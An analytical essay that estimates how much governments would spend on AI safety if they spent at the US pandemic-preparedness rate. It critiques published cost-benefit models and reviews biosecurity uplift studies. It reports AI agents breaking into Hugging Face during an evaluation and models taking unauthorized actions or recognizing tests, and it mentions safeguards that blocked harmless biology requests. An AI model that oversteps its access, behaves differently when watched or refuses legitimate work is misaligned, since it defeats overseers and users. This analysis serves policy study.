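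The most reasonable defense of low spending is that scientists can now make vaccines quickly. If the next vaccine arrives within a year without new investment, preparedness prevents fewer deaths than it would have before 2020. Many people seem reassured. In the YouGov poll, 49% of respondents thought the country was better prepared than before COVID-19.

Even a record-fast vaccine could arrive after a new virus has infected most of the population, and the record depended on years of earlier research on coronaviruses. A government relying on fast vaccines would have had little reason to cancel its mRNA projects in 2025, so confidence in vaccines may help explain what Congress did in 2022 but not the later cuts.

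The public doesn't seem satisfied with the result. In Research!America's *To the best of your knowledge, are the Trump administration and Congress* (2026), 55% said the administration and Congress weren't doing enough to prepare for the next pandemic, and 24% said they were. We can't tell from this how much tax the 55% would pay, but the $25 median suggests that many of them wouldn't pay much.

### Preferences or political decisions

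The budget figures are better evidence of political decisions than of how much governments value preventing deaths. The value per life they imply differs enormously between anthrax and influenza, and between the year before a pandemic and the year after it starts. Differences in risk and in what money can achieve explain some of this variation, but much of it depends on whether a threat seems like a matter of national security, whether a program has organized supporters, and which bill contains the money.

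Decisions about particular measures are more informative, but even the $2.3 million from the spring 2020 mandates is only a minimum. We can't tell from that figure, or from the totals for ordinary years, whether governors would have paid $10 million. The totals are still good evidence of how much the US government tends to spend on a catastrophe that most voters aren't thinking about.

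## AI safety spending implied by the pandemic figures

The US government spends $64,000 to $220,000 a year on medical countermeasures for each expected American death from pandemics. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, spending on AI safety at the same rate would take $22 billion to $75 billion a year. The federal center that tests advanced AI models gets about $10 million.

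Two published analyses start from the value of a statistical life instead of past budgets. Both conclude that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, although one seems to contain a mistake that inflates its results.

### What governments spend on AI safety

We count public money for testing whether advanced AI models have dangerous abilities and for research on keeping such models under control. We exclude spending by AI companies and charities, and government programs that promote AI.

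The US Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in fiscal 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

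The administration has proposed increasing the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The money would pay for work on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological threats, but also for speeding up the adoption of American AI abroad. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). As with BioShield, an authorization wouldn't provide money by itself.

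The UK spends about eight times as much. Its technology department, DSIT, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million (about $80 million) a year through 2029/30. The institute tests models before companies release them, and studies whether they could help with cyberattacks or evade human control. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, plus £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

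The European Union's AI Office enforces rules for the most capable models but also promotes AI. For the broad count, we guess that it spends $50 million a year on safety.

| Spending | Narrow count ($ millions) | Broad count ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| US center | 10 | 10 |
| Other AI research at NIST | – | 45 |
| US National Science Foundation safety grants, announced in 2023 | – | 20 |
| UK AI Security Institute, planned budget | 80 | 80 |
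| UK AI Security Institute, extra money | – | 161 |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | – | 134 |
| Alignment Project | – | 36 |
| EU AI Office (assumed) | – | 50 |
| Total | 90 | 536 |

The broad count is almost certainly too high for these programs, because it treats several one-time sums as if governments spent them all in one year. It also includes company money and some NIST research that has little to do with catastrophes. But it leaves out safety institutes in other countries and any classified work. The US share is $10 million in the narrow count and $75 million in the broad one.

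### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so every estimate of the risk relies on judgment. Some forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction, while others estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential but might leave many people alive.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave a median of 3%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith puts it above 10% before 2070. Shulman and Thornley cite both estimates and say their own view of the risk is closer to Ord's.

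Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, with averages above 10%. These answers are weak evidence, because publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey also changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently.

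All of these estimates date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Forecasters had already underestimated its progress. In June 2022, results on two of four benchmarks fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance ten months earlier. Someone who expected powerful AI much later might now expect the danger sooner, even if their estimate of the total danger hasn't changed.

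### Spending on AI at the pandemic rate

The United States has about 340 million people. A 1% chance that AI kills all of them within ten years averages 0.1% a year, or 340,000 expected deaths a year. The table shows expected deaths for this risk and the forecasts above, multiplied by the pandemic rate of $64,000 to $220,000 per expected death.

| Risk | Expected US deaths a year | Spending a year at the pandemic rate |
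|---|---|---|
| 1% over ten years | 340,000 | $22–75 billion |
| 0.1% over ten years | 34,000 | $2.2–7.5 billion |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 17,000 | $1.1–3.6 billion |
| AI experts in the tournament, 3% by 2100 | 130,000 | $8.4–29 billion |
| AI researchers, 5%, spread over a century | 170,000 | $11–37 billion |
| Ord, 10% over a century | 340,000 | $22–75 billion |
| Carlsmith, 10% by 2070 | 690,000 | $44–150 billion |

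The last three rows are calculated as if an existential catastrophe kills everyone, so they are too high if people could survive one. The tournament rows are too low because they leave out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Superforecasters gave a median probability of about 2% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and counting those deaths would add at least about 45% to their row.

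The annual figure also depends on spreading the forecast risk evenly over many decades. If the superforecasters' 0.38% risk all fell within the next 20 years, expected US deaths would be about 65,000 a year over that period instead of 17,000.

Even with the lowest forecast of AI risk, the pandemic figures imply far more AI safety spending than the current US level. With the superforecasters' 17,000 expected deaths and the broad count of US spending, the government spends about $4,500 per expected death, one-fourteenth of the low end of the pandemic range. With a 1% risk over ten years and the narrow count, it spends $29 per expected death.

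The result depends on which pandemic budget is used. The 2017 budget request for influenza and emerging diseases came to only $13,000 to $44,000 per expected death. At that rate, a 1% risk from AI over ten years implies spending $4.4 billion to $15 billion a year on AI safety.

These amounts may not be worth spending, because the pandemic rate measures spending per expected death, not per death averted. At a VSL of $10 million, spending $22 billion to $75 billion a year breaks even if it averts 2,200 to 7,500 expected deaths a year, or 0.6% to 2.2% of the 340,000. The pandemic figures don't show whether the spending would reduce AI risk by that much.

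### Jones's model

Jones introduces the question with the output that Americans lost to COVID-19 precautions, but the model doesn't depend on that comparison. In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Spending more on safety leaves less to consume now but raises the chance of surviving to enjoy the future. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do as much good if they consumed it.

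If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies this formula:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption, about 180 with a VSL of $10 million and average consumption of $56,000 a year.

In a simple case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% and that 1% more spending lowers that risk by at least 0.01%, which makes the effectiveness 0.01. The formula then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. The calculation includes no benefit to future generations, so a person who cared only about their own survival would reach the same answer.

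The effectiveness of 0.01 is only a plausible-looking low number, and it would change as spending grew. The full model therefore adds a curve for how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left of that part.

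With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year. This is much higher than 1.8% mostly because spending is much more effective on this curve. At that level, increasing spending by 1% lowers the risk by 0.275% rather than 0.01%. The table shows how the best amount changes when a single assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
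|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, such as a risk between 0% and 2% and a removable share between none and all of it. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays at the baseline. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 13%.

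### A problem with the percentages

These percentages look far too high because Jones appears to use ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate what people give up.

We can check this with the baseline result, in which spending is 15.8% of GDP for ten years. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this spending costs each American about $134,000. It lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. The cost is about four times the benefit, so this plan can't be the best one.

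If the cost is counted in every year, even the first dollar spent produces only about 40 cents of benefit in the baseline, so the best amount to spend falls to zero. It stays at zero unless the risk is above roughly 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, it is about 8% of GDP. We estimate that the best amount would be zero in more than 80% of Jones's simulations, rather than a third of them.

The simple case has the same problem, but less severely. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by $10 million gives $1,000 per person, or 1.8% of one year's consumption, as the total worth spending before the risk arrives. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or $34 billion a year for the whole country. This falls within the $22 billion to $75 billion range from the pandemic rate, but the match means little because nobody has measured the 0.01.

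The optimal spending of zero in the corrected baseline is a weak argument against spending a few billion dollars, because the curve Jones uses is meant for spending on the scale of GDP, which is far larger. On that curve, the first billion is hardly more effective than the hundredth. In practice, the first billion should pay for the most promising research and the most important tests. If $1 billion a year for ten years reduced a 1% risk by one-hundredth, to 0.99%, it would avert 34,000 expected American deaths at about $300,000 each, which is excellent value.

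So the model is most useful for showing what the answer depends on. Someone who accepts a VSL of $10 million and a risk of 1% can reasonably favor spending almost nothing or tens of billions of dollars a year, depending on how much they think the money would reduce the risk.

### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley avoid asking for the best amount. They propose a specific package of measures and test whether its benefits exceed its costs.

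Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate the risk over the next century by combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, such an event would kill at least five-ninths of them. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

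They expect their package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list add up to about $320 billion:

| Measures | Cost over ten years ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| The 2022 White House pandemic request, continued for ten years | 176.4 |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | 122.4 |
| Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to 10 |
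| AI safety and governance | Up to 10 |

They assume the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, it would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

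Government analysts give less weight to benefits that come later. Shulman and Thornley use a discount rate of 7% a year, the highest that the White House told agencies to use, and assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade. This reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. They assume that the government pays the full $400 billion at the start, so they don't discount the cost. The benefits are still about 1.6 times the costs.

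About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the analysis doesn't depend on valuing people who haven't been born yet.

The weakest part is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment only restates the assumption more vividly, though 1 in 1,000 does sound like a low bar. They concede that a full defense would take more space than they have.

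AI safety accounts for only 3% of the listed costs, while pandemic measures account for more than 90%. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether governments should spend tens of billions a year on AI. The $10 billion for AI would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, understanding how they work, and designing policies for developing them safely.

We can still use the same method to judge the AI part alone. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. If the risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade is 1%, that spending would have to remove 0.15% of the risk. Spending at the pandemic rate, $220 billion to $750 billion over ten years, would have to remove 3% to 12% of it. This is about five times the earlier break-even share,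 because of the lower VSL, the discounting and the assumption that some people survive.

The $10 billion averages $1 billion a year, about twice what governments now spend on AI safety by the broad count and 100 times the US center's budget.

### Whether a ratio of 1.6 is enough

The package passes the test, but benefits of $1.60 for every dollar are unlikely to impress a finance ministry. Government projects often cost more than planned or achieve less, and running a new program takes staff and attention. Voters would also rather keep some of the money. An official might reasonably want a benefit-cost ratio of at least 3, and could probably find health programs that exceed it.

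Shulman and Thornley reply that they deliberately chose cautious assumptions to test whether the package would still pass. They think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is more realistic, which would raise the ratio above 5. If they also use the Department of Transportation's main VSL at the time, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises above 20.

The reply is convincing for the VSL and the discount rate, because agencies already use the less cautious value of each. Changing only those two raises the ratio from 1.6 to about 4, enough to satisfy an official who wants at least 3. The ratio reaches 20 only if the package would also reduce the risk by 0.5 points, and a skeptical official has no particular reason to believe it would.

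Presenting the parts of the package separately might be more persuasive to a finance ministry, because a single ratio for the whole package hides large differences between them. If the $10 billion for AI provided even a tenth of the 0.1-point reduction, its own ratio would be about 6.5, using the same cautious VSL and discount rate.

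## Whether pandemic spending is a fair guide for AI risk

The figure of $22 billion to $75 billion a year for AI safety is based on the assumption that an expected death from AI warrants as much spending as an expected death from a pandemic. The two threats differ in several ways, some of which are reasons to spend less on AI and others to spend more.

### Forecasts instead of a record

Estimates of pandemic deaths draw on centuries of records, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on judgment alone.

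Lawmakers nearly quadrupled the biodefense budget after anthrax letters killed five people, so they don't always insist on a record of past deaths before spending. But the increase shows only that they were willing to spend. The history of attacks didn't clearly justify even the smallest version of that budget, which makes it an awkward precedent for arguing that AI spending would be wise.

Forecasts of pandemic risk also vary widely, which makes the spread in the AI forecasts less unusual. Estimates of expected US deaths from natural pandemics run from 7,000 to 105,000 a year, a factor of 15. The AI forecasts run from 17,000 to 690,000, a factor of about 40, and would vary more if they included people who think the risk is close to zero. Governments already spend money on the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen, even though the experts' median estimate of that risk is 100 times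 the superforecasters'.

Judgments about AI have sometimes been badly wrong, in some cases because they underestimated its progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They misjudged the speed of progress rather than the chance of disaster, but the error suggests they expected the danger too late.

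### How much risk a dollar removes

Estimates of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented worldwide differ by a factor of eight, but the US program looks cheap even by the lowest estimate. No comparable estimate exists for AI safety work. The table shows the cost per American death averted at three levels of spending, assuming AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

| Share of the risk removed | $1 billion a year | $22 billion a year | $75 billion a year |
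|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $29,000 | $650,000 | $2.2 million |
| 1% | $290,000 | $6.5 million | $22 million |
| 0.1% | $2.9 million | $65 million | $220 million |
| 0.01% | $29 million | $650 million | $2.2 billion |

At a VSL of $10 million, spending $22 billion a year is well worth the money if it removes a tenth of the risk, acceptable if it removes a hundredth, and not worth it if it removes a thousandth. We have no evidence to tell us which of these reductions to expect. Jones's model is just as sensitive to how well spending works, since the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as the baseline assumes.

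Researchers can measure how models behave on tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will take unauthorized actions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the new one 0% of the time.

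That is real progress on a specific fault. To estimate how much it reduces catastrophic risk, we would need to know how much of that risk comes from this fault and whether the model behaves equally well outside tests. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Safer models may also encourage people to take more risk. OpenAI tells customers they can delegate to the new model with greater confidence, and people who delegate more are more exposed to any remaining faults.

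Not knowing which methods work is a much better objection to spending $22 billion a year than to spending $1 billion. The smaller sum breaks even if it removes just 0.03% of the risk, and part of it could fund research into which methods work. Clinical trials were only about 7% of what the US spent on mRNA vaccines. But methods for preventing extinction are harder to test, because researchers can't measure extinctions in an experiment the way they count infections in a vaccine trial.

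### Companies that can pay or follow rules

Unlike a natural virus, advanced AI comes from companies that can be taxed or sued. Jones says their actions have "huge externalities", meaning costs that fall on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

Public spending may be the wrong measure of a country's effort to reduce AI risk. Suppose a law makes AI companies spend $5 billion a year on testing and security. The federal budget would show only the cost of enforcing the law, so a country with strict rules could look negligent if we compared budgets alone.

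Rules can also deprive people of benefits that never appear in any budget. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that when Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but sometimes on harmless requests. It also says that models of this kind are speeding up the development of new treatments. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology. Virologists help develop vaccines, so even the narrower blocks could slow pandemic preparedness, although vetted users can get a version with fewer restrictions.

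Delaying AI altogether could do far more harm. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually let doctors prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 30,000 more deaths. To save as many Americans, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points, or 1% of a 1% risk. If AI would prevent 10% of deaths, the delay would have to remove about 9% of that 1% risk. Both thresholds fall if we count years of life, because most people who die of illness are old.

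According to earlier work that Jones cites, fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. This is a serious argument against stopping AI, but a weak one against safeguards that barely slow medical research.

If companies were made responsible for AI risk, they would have to pay in advance, because nobody can collect damages after an extinction. Governments would still need to fund experts who can check companies' tests and do research that no company would profit from. If each expert costs $250,000 a year, the US center's $10 million pays for 40 of them.

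### Time to respond

Governments could make up for some of their poor preparation for COVID-19 by spending heavily once people were dying. The first vaccines reached Americans about 11 months after scientists sequenced the virus, soon enough to protect most people before their first infection.

How much time governments would have to respond to an AI catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. A pathogen made with AI's help would still take time to spread, so vaccines and masks could save many people. An AI system that escaped human control might leave no time to respond, or might cause years of smaller incidents first.

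For both reversible and irreversible threats, Anthropic's risk report concludes that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend) is likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. If a model had hidden misalignment throughout its behavior, which Anthropic considers very unlikely, the company rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely". Anthropic is judging its own products, and it also warns that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

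Small incidents can prompt a quick response. OpenAI built its new test within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But we can't count on seeing a harmless version of a serious failure first.

If an AI catastrophe left no time to respond, preparedness budgets would be too low to guide spending on AI risk, because they leave out what society spends after a pandemic starts. If a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the $62 billion spent on vaccines averages $1.2 billion a year, and the lost output averages $17 billion. Adding both to the $6.7 billion preparedness budget gives about $25 billion a year, or $240,000 to $830,000 per expected death. At that rate, a 1% risk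 of an AI catastrophe over ten years implies spending $81 billion to $280 billion a year.

I wouldn't put much weight on that range. People gave up most of the output because they could see others dying and knew that staying home would protect them. Before an AI catastrophe, they wouldn't see others dying or know what would protect them.

### A ceiling or a mistake

People who accept all the pandemic figures can still draw opposite lessons. Some might conclude that governments won't pay much more than these amounts to prevent remote catastrophes, so it's unrealistic to ask for more for AI. Others might conclude that low budgets were a mistake that led to deaths in 2020, and that AI policy shouldn't repeat it.

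Spending per expected death is an average over whole budgets, so it doesn't set a ceiling, and budgets may be lower than voters would like because prevention seems to win few votes. The evidence for a ceiling on total spending is slightly stronger, since people in surveys offered nearly the same amount whatever the health benefit. If they have a rough sum in mind for preventing any one catastrophe, YouGov's median of $25 a year would provide about $3.6 billion for AI, however many deaths it threatened. That is far below $22 billion but almost 50 times the broad count of US spending on AI safety.

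The second lesson requires evidence that more money would have helped, and for pandemics that evidence is good. Replacing the masks used in 2009 would have cost little, for example, and hospitals needed them in 2020. If the right pandemic budget includes the $11.2 billion a year that agencies say is missing, governments should spend $170,000 to $600,000 per expected death. Spending at the same rate on a 1% AI risk would come to $58 billion to $200 billion a year. But AI safety has no cheap product that we know would work, as masks would have, so evidence of underspending on pandemics doesn't show that governments should spend that much on AI.

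### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis normally judges each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can go wrong when the projects are large compared with the economy.

In their example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at that date. Preventing either one alone is worth a sacrifice of up to 40%, so it passes a cost-benefit test. The table shows the outcomes when normal consumption is 1. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, so each further loss of consumption lowers welfare by more than the last.

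| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one catastrophe is the best choice, even though each project would be worth its cost on its own. After paying for the first, people have less left, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up at most 33% of what remains to prevent the second, but preventing it costs 35%.

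Choosing the best single project first and then adding others doesn't always lead to the best plan. Martin and Pindyck also describe a case with three catastrophes where the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best overall plan is to prevent the other two and not the first.

This result matters if AI safety would take 15.8% of GDP, as in Jones's baseline. It matters much less at $22 billion to $75 billion, or 0.08% to 0.26% of US GDP, because the ordinary test works for small projects as long as there aren't too many of them. At that scale, AI and pandemics compete mainly because lawmakers limit total spending on prevention. If that total is fixed, the money should go wherever it averts the most deaths per dollar, but nobody knows how many deaths a dollar spent on AI safety would avert.

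Other threats can also make it more valuable to prevent a given catastrophe. In the example, people would give up 33% of consumption to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% when the other also threatens them, because they expect to be poorer and need the remaining consumption more. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) extend the analysis to deaths and estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth more than 10% of consumption every year, partly because economic disasters also threaten people.

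A risk of extinction from AI has the opposite effect, since saving people from a pandemic is worth less if AI may soon kill them anyway. This effect is small unless the risk is large.

Another caveat in the 2020 paper is that people might pay much more than the VSL implies to avoid a large chance of death. An average American's annual risk of dying in a pandemic is about 1 in 3,000, even on the high estimate. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would be worth $1 million per person, or nearly 12 times annual GDP per person. The usual method is therefore more reliable for valuing a small cut in AI risk than for valuing the removal of a large risk.

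### AI's effect on pandemic risk

AI could help someone create and release a pathogen, in which case some pandemic spending would also reduce AI risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which AI lets another 10% of science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss equivalent to about $100 billion.

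The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar forecast. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test.

An AI model's good test scores don't show that it can help an amateur in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models give such help, using 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks modeling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

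In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

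A later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), makes the result less reassuring. It found that many participants failed one task because the AI gave them wrong advice, not only because they lacked practical skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded. But the notebooks show that only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

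Evidence on newer models is mixed:

- On computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that novices with AI even beat experts.
- Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used AI to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither of the two models it tested gave them material help. But the trial had only 20 participants and one large outlier, and involved no laboratory work.
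- Anthropic's September system card judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.
- SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest model scored about 61% on the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 21.6% for experts. It found no sudden improvement over earlier models.

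Experts who use AI may be a greater concern than novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test many more designs than before. In an exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model isn't yet over Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that such exercises would give warning of a sudden improvement. Anthropic has already blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

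The Hong trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn amateurs into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what an expert could do with a model from late 2026.

Some of the most promising safeguards would cost governments little. The surveyed experts put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These are judgments about a hypothetical case, but if they are roughly right, rules requiring these measures could remove most of the added risk.

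Vaccines, masks and sewage sequencing could reduce the harm from an attack that these rules failed to stop. If a tenth of a 1% AI risk comes from engineered pandemics, that adds 34,000 expected American deaths a year to the 30,000 to 105,000 from natural pandemics. The $6.7 billion preparedness budget would then break even if it prevented 0.5% to 1% of the combined deaths, compared with 0.6% to 2.2% of natural pandemic deaths alone. Spending on the rest of the AI risk at the pandemic rate would come to $20 billion to $67 billion a year, compared with $22 billion to $75 billion for all of it. Sequencing and fast vaccine development would help more against engineered pandemics than stockpiles of drugs for known diseases, which might do nothing against a new pathogen.
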